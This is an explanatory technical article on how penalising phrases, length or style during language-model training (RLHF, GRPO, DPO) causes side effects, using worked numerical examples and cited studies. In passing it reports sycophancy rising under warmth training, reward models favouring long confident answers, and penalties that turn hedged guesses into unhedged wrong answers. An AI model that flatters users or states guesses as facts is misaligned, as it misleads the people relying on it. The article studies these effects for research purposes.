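# Side effects of penalising words, length and style when training language models

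## What is an output-level penalty, and what counts as a side effect?

An output-level penalty is a training signal that lowers the score of a language model's response because of a feature of its text, such as a particular phrase, its length or its tone. Developers use these penalties to remove verbal habits, shorten answers and keep a consistent voice. The penalty depends only on the text, so it is the same whether the answer is true or false, learned or guessed. But training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that also store what it has learned and determine its behaviour in every other kind of conversation, so removing a phrase may alter these too.

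The *targeted feature* is the feature the developer means to change. A *side effect* is a change in anything else that would not have occurred without the penalty. It need not be harmful or unexpected.

### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a response, the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This process defines a probability distribution over whole responses to each prompt, which researchers call the *policy*.

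Lambert's *Lecture 1* describes the usual order of training. Pretraining comes first, and teaches the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example responses of the kind they want, then train the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each token in those examples.

Many desirable qualities are easier to judge than to demonstrate, so developers train a *reward model* to score them. People, or another AI model, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give the winner a higher score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that one response beats the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The score only approximates quality. Long, confident-sounding answers can earn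 high scores without being more helpful, as Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*. This is one reason developers add length penalties.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to earn higher scores. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left unchecked, this can drive a model into repeated text or outright nonsense, so developers add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the *reference model*, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The policy π is trained to maximise

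$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the KL term averages, over the policy's own responses, the difference between the log-probability that the policy gives a response and the log-probability that the reference model gives it. The term grows large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never have written, Lambert explains in *Regularization*. The number β sets the price. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula, in which each response keeps its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

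Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI used GRPO to train a reasoning model, with 16 responses per question and a β of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

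Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning (Lambert, *Direct Alignment Algorithms*). The developer supplies pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, comparing each with its probability under the reference model.

### How a constraint on text enters training

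The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) shortened a model's answers by training on the reward model's score minus λ × (number of tokens)/100. With λ = 4, a 200-token answer loses 8 points. A phrase penalty works the same way, but is based on how many times the phrase appears instead of the number of tokens.

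In an invented example of GRPO training with such a penalty, four answers to one question score 5, 5, 3 and 3 before the penalty is applied. The average is 4, so without the penalty, training would make the two good answers more likely and the two poor ones less likely. If the first answer contains "I think" and the penalty subtracts two points for that phrase, the scores become 3, 5, 3 and 3, with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the first answer −0.58, the same as the two poor ones. Training then lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the parts that made it good.

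Developers can also reward a feature they want. DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags, and gave this reward the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Later, because the model mixed English and Chinese in its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before the final answer), the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Under GRPO, adding one point for using the tags gives the same training signal as subtracting one point for omitting them, because the method subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any constant added to every reward.

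In preference training, the unwanted text goes into the rejected half of a pair. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) narrowed the pair to a single token in *Antislop*, a study of overused phrases in AI writing. In one example, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected continuation is "Elara", a name that language models use far too often, and the preferred ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Their method, final token preference optimisation, shifts probability among those names and keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its old values. Ordinary DPO more often compares complete responses, which differ in many ways besides the unwanted phrase.

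SFT does not use a score, so a developer who wants fewer apologies can change the examples that the model imitates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's team identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and adjusted how many of the training examples contained them. Other developers rewrite examples in a new tone. Findings about imitation do not automatically apply to penalties. A model that imitates rewritten examples learns from everything in them, including anything else the rewriting changed.

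All of these methods change the weights. Two common alternatives leave them alone.

A ban can be applied while the model generates text. The crudest version makes a token almost impossible to draw, which can also block words that nobody meant to ban. Paech and colleagues point out that if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first piece blocks every other word that begins with it. Their own sampler waits until the whole unwanted phrase has appeared, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This is more precise, but frequent backtracking cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list of banned phrases. This slowdown is a practical reason to move a constraint into training, which Paech and colleagues did by using the sampler's corrections as training data.

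The other alternative is an instruction in the prompt. It is easy to add, though Paech and colleagues describe its effect as limited and warn that naming a forbidden word may encourage it. It is also easy to undo, whereas no simple command restores a habit that training has removed from the weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, which the company traced largely to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for that model in Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who preferred the earlier behaviour.

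Bans and instructions can still cause problems. A ban may force an awkward sentence, and a prompt that asks for warmth may make answers worse. But these problems last only while the ban or prompt is in place.

### Five kinds of side effect

Suppose a developer penalises the phrase "I think" in a model's answers to customers, and the phrase disappears from those answers. The table lists five other things that might happen, each with an invented example.

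| Side effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same content returns in other words | The model writes "I believe the shop opens at nine" |
| Correlated change | A property that tends to accompany the targeted feature moves too | The model also drops "probably" and states its guesses as facts |
| Spread | The trained change appears in settings where no penalty applied | Characters in the model's short stories stop saying "I think" |
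| Lost ability | The model does worse at something it could do before | The model gets more history questions wrong |
| Character shift | The model's general manner or values change across many unrelated situations | The model becomes domineering and brushes aside objections on any subject |

Whether rewording matters depends on the developer's aim. If the developer penalised "I think" only because the model overused it, a switch to "I believe" is a partial success, provided the model doesn't start overusing that phrase too. The switch achieves nothing if the aim was to make the model commit to its claims. Rewording can also happen without training. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models evaded bans applied at generation time by using small spelling changes and closely related word forms.

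Correlated change and lost ability often occur together, but they need to be measured separately. For any attempt to remove a bias from a reward, Lamparth and colleagues ask whether some other surface feature changed and whether the true quality of the responses rose or fell. Any combination of results is possible. A length penalty might make a model sound more confident and still improve its answers overall, because cutting padding does more good than the added confidence does harm. It might also make answers worse without visibly changing their tone.

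Spread occurs when the change that the developer trained for also appears in settings where it wasn't wanted, so the target has to specify a setting as well as a feature. For example, if the developer wants to remove "I think" only from customer answers, its loss from fiction is a side effect. A character shift is a change in behaviour that the penalty didn't target in any setting. It is the most serious of the five and the hardest to establish, since a handful of odd answers can look like a new personality.

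### Why a claim of a side effect needs a control

Training changes a model in many ways, with or without a penalty. The policy shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, the choice of prompts affects what the model learns, and further training of any kind can erode older skills. Comparing the model before and after training therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from these other effects.

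A penalty's side effect on trivia accuracy is the difference in score between two copies of a model, one trained with the penalty and one without. Both copies must start from the same point and train on the same prompts, with the same settings and for the same number of steps. Suppose the model answers 60% of the questions correctly before training and 50% after training with the penalty. If the copy trained without the penalty scores 52%, the penalty accounts for only two of the ten points lost. If that copy scores 65%, the penalty lowered the score by fifteen points.

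Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison by including runs with λ set to zero. They trained a small Llama model at three strengths of length penalty, using four random seeds at each strength because runs with identical settings differ somewhat by chance. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 0.56 to 0.41 as the penalty rose. In the runs without a penalty, accuracy stayed where it had been before training, so RLHF alone did not cause the drop.

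A control can also reveal an effect that a before-and-after comparison would miss. DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for using one language. Language consistency steadily worsened without the reward but stayed level with it, so the reward had prevented a decline. A before-and-after comparison of the rewarded run alone would have shown no change. The model trained with the reward performed slightly worse on coding than the one trained without it, and about the same on mathematics.

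Studies that use imitation have no λ to set to zero, so they need a different control. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer responses and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on consequential tasks. Any fine-tuning on those conversations might have done the same. To check this, the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes fine-tuning two of the models on the same conversations with the same settings, but with the responses rewritten to be cold and direct. Error rates in the cold models changed by between −3 and +13 points, which the preprint describes as little or no degradation. This is good evidence that the warm style did most of the harm, but weaker evidence that the fine-tuning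 itself did none, because a rise of 13 points is not small and a cold style may have effects of its own.

To trace the source of the goblins, OpenAI compared outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to score the former higher. It also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. This is strong evidence about where the habit came from. But OpenAI's account includes no otherwise identical model trained without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how often the words would have appeared anyway.

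## What would a penalty change if training worked perfectly?

Suppose training always found the policy with the highest possible score, where the score is the average reward minus β times the KL term. Side effects caused by imperfect training would disappear, but those that are part of the best policy under the penalty would remain. Working out that policy therefore shows which side effects come from the penalty itself.

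### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt, a policy divides a total probability of 100% among all possible responses. If moving a sliver of probability from one response to another would raise the score, the division isn't the best one. At the best division, a little extra probability must therefore be worth the same on every response. For a response y, it is worth the reward R(y) minus a KL cost, which grows as the policy makes y more likely than the reference model did:

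$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{the same constant for every } y$$

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call the formula the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Perfect training only reweights responses that the reference model could already write, so a response with zero probability before training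 still has zero probability afterwards.

A penalty λ on a certain phrase lowers the reward of every response that contains it from R to R − λ. Since exp((R − λ)/β) equals exp(R/β) × exp(−λ/β), the weight of each of those responses is multiplied by exp(−λ/β). Z therefore shrinks, which raises the probabilities of all the other responses by one common factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change.

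Other rewards, such as a reward for correct answers, enter the formula as separate factors. So the penalty changes the best policy only by scaling down the probabilities of responses that contain the phrase and scaling up the rest. This comparison between the best policies with and without the penalty defines a side effect.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula in toy training runs. When two answers had equal rewards, the one that started out less likely never became more likely than the other. In another test, a response with a reward of 0.75 started out almost seven times as likely as one with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts that the higher-reward response becomes the more likely one when β falls below about 0.132, and in the trained policies this switch happened between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

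The effect of a penalty λ depends on the ratio λ/β. A penalty equal to β multiplies the odds of an affected response, relative to an unaffected one, by 0.37, and a penalty of 10β multiplies them by about 0.00005. Developers often set β very low. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another that started out equally likely. At such settings, even a small penalty would effectively ban the affected responses if training reached the optimum.

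Two common practices complicate this. GRPO weights the KL penalty differently from the textbook objective, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the penalty's effective weight shrinks as the policy concentrates on a single output. Some developers also replace the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, the factor exp(−λ/β) would apply again each round, giving exp(−3λ/β) after three rounds. The KL penalty would therefore no longer limit the total change.

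### A worked example with hedged answers

A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt, such as "I think". Suppose a developer penalises hedges with λ = 2β, and a user asks a question the model doesn't know the answer to. The numbers below are invented. The penalty multiplies the probability of each hedged answer by exp(−2), or about 0.135. Dividing the values for all answers, hedged or not, by their new total of 0.395 gives the final probabilities.

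| Answer | Before | After multiplying | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | 50% | 0.068 | 17% |
| Hedged and right | 20% | 0.027 | 7% |
| Plain and wrong | 25% | 0.250 | 63% |
| Plain and right | 5% | 0.050 | 13% |

The model now gives a wrong answer without hedging 63% of the time, up from 25%. Its accuracy falls from 25% to about 20%, although the reward didn't penalise accuracy.

The cause is a change in the mix of answers. Before training, 29% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 17% of the plain ones, and both figures are the same afterwards. But plain answers now make up 76% of the total instead of 30%, so the model gives more of the less accurate kind. The same arithmetic applies to any other property of a response:

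$$\text{change in average} = \text{rise in share of plain answers} \times (\text{average among plain} - \text{average among hedged})$$

Here the change in accuracy is 0.46 × (0.17 − 0.29), a fall of about 5.5 points. If plain and hedged answers were equally accurate before training, accuracy would not change. Politeness, length or the use of technical terms would still change if they differed between the two groups.

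The effect can also go the other way. Suppose the model's answers are initially 60% hedged and wrong, 10% hedged and right, 15% plain and wrong, and 15% plain and right. Accuracy is again 25%, but plain answers are now more reliable than hedged ones, and the same penalty raises accuracy to 41%. A developer can't predict the direction of the effect from the penalty alone, and has to measure how accuracy correlates with hedging in the model's own answers.

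Unhedged wrong answers become more common in both cases, rising from 25% to 63% in the first and from 15% to 38% in the second. Every unhedged answer becomes about 2.5 times as likely, whether it is right or wrong. This matters to users who take an unhedged answer as a sign that the model knows. Something similar may have happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, since their models also became more confident as they became less accurate.

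The same arithmetic applies to rewording. If the developer penalises "I think" but not "I believe", answers that say "I believe" count as plain and also become 2.5 times as likely. Under the best policy, rewordings gain in the same proportion as everything else that escapes the penalty, so a synonym that the model rarely used will still be fairly rare.

Perfect training rules out some side effects, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the developer penalises "I think" only in answers to customers, the best policy for other prompts stays the same, so the model would still use the phrase in stories and its manner in unrelated conversations would not change. If a narrow penalty does spread to other settings or alter a model's general character, the cause must be some difference between real training and this ideal.

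### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that never changes the best policy. They wanted to give a learning agent hints along the way without changing what it should ultimately do.

Careless hints can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses one point for each move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds three points for every move towards the goal. The bicycle can then gain one point by going forwards and back again, and can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

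The remedy is to charge three points for moving away from the goal as well. A move forwards and back then costs two points overall, just as it did without the hints. Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this idea. They assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and for every move from s to a new state s′ they add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and γ = 1 weights them all equally. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and a move is the choice of the next token. With γ = 1, the rewards added over a response of T tokens are

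$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If every finished response has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the prompt, so all responses to the prompt gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In the formula for the best policy, the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which Z cancels. The result also holds for γ below 1.

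*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), citing work by Grześ, notes that the potential must be zero in the final state. This matters even more for text, because each finished response is a different final state. If final potentials could vary, Φ(s_T) could be any score of the completed text, and the "hint" would be an ordinary reward.

A per-token penalty grows with the length of the answer, so it does not telescope. At α points per token, a 100-token answer loses 100α points and a 200-token answer loses 200α. Rewriting the penalty as a potential would cancel it. If Φ(s) were −α times the number of tokens so far, each new token would subtract α points, but the finished response must have a potential of zero, so the last step would add back everything that had been subtracted.

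A potential-based phrase penalty would likewise subtract λ from the reward when the phrase appeared and add λ back at the end of the response. A real penalty never adds λ back, so it must change the best KL-regularised policy for any prompt where the reference model sometimes, but not always, writes the phrase.

Training can use length as a hint without penalising it. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much of a response remains to be written, and they propose using this prediction as a potential. Each token would earn a small reward if it brought the response closer to its end, but a short answer would gain no overall advantage over a long one. They have not yet tried this in reinforcement learning.

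### What the theorem does and does not guarantee

The theorem guarantees that the added reward doesn't change how policies rank by total reward, so the best policy remains the best. It doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy, or that training will proceed as it would have without the added reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting from different estimates of each action's value. A good potential speeds up learning, but according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a poor one wastes exploration and slows it down. Even a potential-based reward may therefore produce a different model if developers stop training early.

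Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Any added reward that isn't potential-based leads to a worse policy in at least one task, though not necessarily in every task. For example, if the highest-scoring answer to a question doesn't contain "I think", it still has the highest score after a penalty on "I think". The KL-regularised policy changes anyway, because it spreads probability over many answers rather than always giving the top one. A developer who penalises a phrase wants the policy to change, so a change in the best policy isn't a fault in itself, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that only the phrase will change.

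With a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by a positive number can change the optimal policy, although Ng, Harada and Russell also list this change as harmless when there is no such penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward while keeping β fixed has the same effect as halving β. The policy then moves further from the reference model, even though the ranking of the responses is unchanged.

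### Removing unwanted text with the smallest possible change

If a penalty has to change the best policy, the natural aim is to change it as little as possible. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) define this as choosing, among all policies that never produce the unwanted text, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. That policy sets the probability of every unwanted response to zero and scales up the rest in proportion, which gives the original model's distribution conditional on the unwanted text not appearing.

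This is also what the penalty formula approaches as λ/β grows without limit. In the first hedging example, removing every hedged answer lowers accuracy from 25% to 17%, more than any finite penalty does. The change is minimal in that it preserves the odds among the permitted answers, but it does not preserve accuracy or anything else that was correlated with the hedge.

The effect of a penalty on accuracy can depend on whether training removes whole responses or single tokens. Suppose the model always puts its hedge at the end, as in "The answer is Lima, I think". Removing whole hedged responses still lowers accuracy to 17%, because it discards the answers too. Removing only the tokens "I think" doesn't change which answer the model chooses, so accuracy stays at 25%, but every wrong answer now lacks its hedge. If the hedge comes first, the two methods give the same result, because the model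 hasn't yet chosen its answer when the tokens are removed. A penalty subtracted from the reward, as in the earlier GRPO example, works on whole responses.

Targeted negative training, by Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, works on tokens. They let the original model write responses, then mark the unwanted tokens in them. They then train the model to match the original model's distribution over next tokens, except that at each marked position they remove the marked token and scale up the others. Older methods lowered the probability of bad tokens without specifying where the lost probability should go.

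One test of targeted negative training used T5, a model with 220 million parameters that had been trained to reply to online comments. A classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of its replies. The version of targeted negative training that stayed closest to the original model cut this to 1.9%. Unlikelihood training, a leading older method, cut it to 1.7%, but it also produced 1,122 cases of stray question marks, compared with 4 in the original model's replies. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which identical texts score 100, the replies from targeted negative training scored 61 against the originals, and those from unlikelihood training scored 37.

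Even in the better result, training changed far more replies than necessary. Because the model always produced its most probable next token, a perfect update would have left every non-toxic reply, about 92% of the total, exactly as it was. Only 40% of all replies stayed the same. The advantage over older methods was also smaller on another task, stopping a model from inventing details in summaries. In a larger model with a billion parameters, targeted negative training preserved the original summaries better only until it had removed about half of the invented details. After that, the older methods stayed closer to the original, though they introduced many more obvious errors.

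### What the ideal leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer can adjust the probability of every response to every prompt, but real training uses a limited number of prompts and a few sampled responses to each. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi generally removed less of the unwanted text when they trained on less data. They also warn that their method could make unflagged bad words more common. This is the rewording effect again, since the probability taken from a flagged word must go to other words.

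Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps the odds among equally rewarded answers fixed. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of such training, in which several correct answers earn the same reward. The answer that starts with even a slight lead ends up with all the probability. This happens because an answer that is already common gains probability faster, even though any mixture of the correct answers would score equally well.

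The formula's most important omission is that a model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training therefore can't adjust each probability separately, although the formula assumes it can.

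## Why does real training change more than the penalised text?

Real training changes a policy through many small updates to its weights. Each update is based on a few sampled responses and also affects text the developer did not want to change.

### One score for every token

A penalty on "I think" targets two words, but GRPO applies a response's score to every token in it. Suppose a customer asks when a shop opens, and the model gives four equally good answers, only one of which contains "I think". If that answer is also the only one to mention that the shop is closed on Sundays, training makes the model less likely to mention that too.

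If a harmless remark is equally common in hedged and unhedged answers, its gains and losses cancel over many samples, and only text that tends to accompany the hedge keeps losing probability. With only a handful of answers per question, the gains and losses cancel only roughly, so harmless text can become more or less likely by chance.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that penalties for wrong answers have the same problem. In one example, a model had to count the odd numbers among the primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

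To measure the harm, they made a single GRPO update for each question, starting from the same weights each time, and checked how much the probability of the right answers changed. For some questions it barely rose, or even fell. Without the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times as large. For one of the questions with little or no gain, the answer penalised as wrong was correct but in the wrong format. An output-level penalty does the same thing when it marks down a correct answer for its form.

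Removing all penalties on tokens in wrong answers lowered a small Qwen model's average score on five maths tests from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues got 41.9 by exempting only the tokens that most resembled the reasoning in right answers. Gains in other small models ranged from about 1 to 2.4 points. These gains are modest, since one of the tests has only 30 questions, and one more correct answer on it adds 0.7 points to the average.

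In a model that uses tools, the damage can build up until training fails. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with GRPO to write a search query, read the results and then answer. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a right answer, and GRPO penalised those searches too. The probability of right answers began to fall around step 60, while rewards were still rising. After step 120 it fell sharply, and the model eventually wrote random tokens. The search results also contributed, because unfamiliar text makes a model less sure what to write next. A fix that protects tokens from unintended drops in probability raised test scores by 37% to 45% relative to ordinary GRPO, though much of that gain presumably comes from avoiding the collapse.

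### Where the lost probability goes

Even a penalty on exactly the right token affects the other tokens unevenly. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. One training step against a token lowers its logit by the step size times one minus its probability, and raises every other token's logit by the step size times that other token's own probability.

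Suppose the model has written "The shop" and is choosing between four words, with the invented probabilities below. The developer penalises "probably". With a step size of 1, the logits change by −0.50, +0.30, +0.15 and +0.05. The "ideal" columns show the best policy from the previous section, which cuts "probably" by the same amount but multiplies the probabilities of the other three words by a common factor.

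| Next word | Before | After one step | Ideal for the same cut | After three steps | Ideal for the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably (penalised) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| always | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| usually | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| normally | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

After one step, the difference from the ideal is small. The probability of "always" has grown by 44% and that of "normally" by 12%, whereas the ideal policy raises both by 35%. But the gap widens with each step, because "always" gains the most and its higher probability makes its next push larger. After three steps, "always" has a probability of 75%, and "normally" is less likely than at the start, although the penalty didn't apply to it. The model has replaced a hedge with an overclaim only because "always" was originally the second most likely word.

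Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the *squeezing effect*. The intuition, from Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), is that raising a common token's logit is the most efficient way to shrink the penalised token's probability, because it adds the most to the total that every token's score is divided by. In the thesis's simplified model, the likeliest alternative always gains probability.

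The effect is stronger when the penalised token is already rare. If the developer penalises "normally" instead, one step cuts it from 5% to about 1%, and "probably" rises from 50% to 58%. That rise is about twice what "normally" lost, because "always" and "usually" fall too.

This makes the source of the penalised text important. DPO usually works from a fixed list of rejected responses, and can keep lowering their probability long after the model has become unlikely to produce them. In GRPO, the model writes the responses itself, so training seldom penalises text that the model is already unlikely to produce.

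DPO also raises a preferred response, which cancels the squeezing when both responses share the same preceding text. The two sets of changes then add up to a rise for the preferred token and an equal fall for the rejected one, and no other logit moves. Once the responses diverge, the changes no longer cancel because each later token follows different text. The thesis tested this on a toy model with 16 tokens, using random preferred and rejected sequences of equal length. Training on preferred sequences alone flattened the model's probabilities, while training on both concentrated them on a few tokens.

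The same pattern appeared when Ren and Sutherland trained a language model with DPO. Nearly every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. Probability moved to the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position. Some of the model's answers degenerated into loops, such as thanking the user over and over. To counter this, they ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely under the model. After four rounds of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard version in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

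### How a change reaches other prompts

The ideal policy treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses one set of weights for all of them. Before it computes the logits, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a *hidden representation*, written h. In the thesis's simplified model, only the final layer, which turns h into logits, can change. A penalty applied on prompt x then changes the logits on another prompt x′ by

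$$\Delta z(x') = \eta\,(h_x \cdot h_{x'})\,(p - e)$$

where η is the learning rate, p lists the token probabilities on x, and e is 1 for the penalised token and 0 for the rest. The product h_x · h_x′ measures how much the two representations overlap. So the second prompt receives the same changes as the first, scaled by the overlap. Only a prompt with no overlap stays as it was.

Suppose a character in a story is about to describe the shop, and the four words have the same probabilities as before. If the changes apply at half strength to this prompt, one training step that penalises "probably" in customer answers also cuts the word's probability in the story from 50% to 41%, even though no story appeared in training. The KL penalty does little to prevent this directly, because developers compute it only on the training prompts.

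In a full model the earlier layers change too, which makes the spread harder to predict. Ren and Sutherland still saw signs of it during DPO. Responses unlike anything in the training data quickly lost probability, and the model's top choices gained probability even after unrelated text. Preference training can therefore shift probabilities well beyond its own examples, but these results don't show that a phrase penalty would noticeably change a model's stories.

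### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and this ratio can improve even when both responses become less likely. If the preferred response falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, the ratio rises from 2 to 10. The 19 percentage points they lose go to responses outside the pair.

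Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training improves the preference objective but lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They consider it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Each run of their simplest experiments used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The answers were one token long. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

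| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Some of the answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |

The probability could go to harmless variants when the two answers had opposite meanings, but it often went to answers that meant the opposite of both when the two were similar in meaning.

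Squeezing can't explain this, since single-token answers share all their preceding text and those changes cancel. Razin and colleagues explain it using the vector that the model stores for each token. A token's logit is the product of its vector and the hidden representation, and DPO moves that representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), which cancels the first number, the one that separates denial from agreement. Moving the representation along (0, −1) doesn't change the logit of "No" but raises that of "Yes". Training also raises the logit of "No" directly by changing its vector, but in these experiments that wasn't enough.

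The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and had each write two answers to every request in a set. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusing over complying. When both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the better one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training had mostly penalised one refusal in favour of another.

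To find the pairs responsible, they derived a score from the hidden representations at each token of the two answers. If H⁺ is the sum of these for the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^{+} \cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^{2}$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. In tests on general preference data, training on groups of pairs with higher scores always reduced the probability of the preferred answers more. On the refusal data, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting the score for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This also worked better than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked too, but refusals fell again when more were kept, so the filter has to discard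 most of the data.

These results concern preference pairs, not a penalty subtracted from a reward, but they matter to developers who put an unwanted phrase or style in the rejected answer. If the two answers differ only in "I think", the model may represent them almost identically. However, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement, so developers have to check the model's representations and not just the wording. The pairs with high scores also often had a longer rejected answer, as do the pairs a developer creates when training for brevity.

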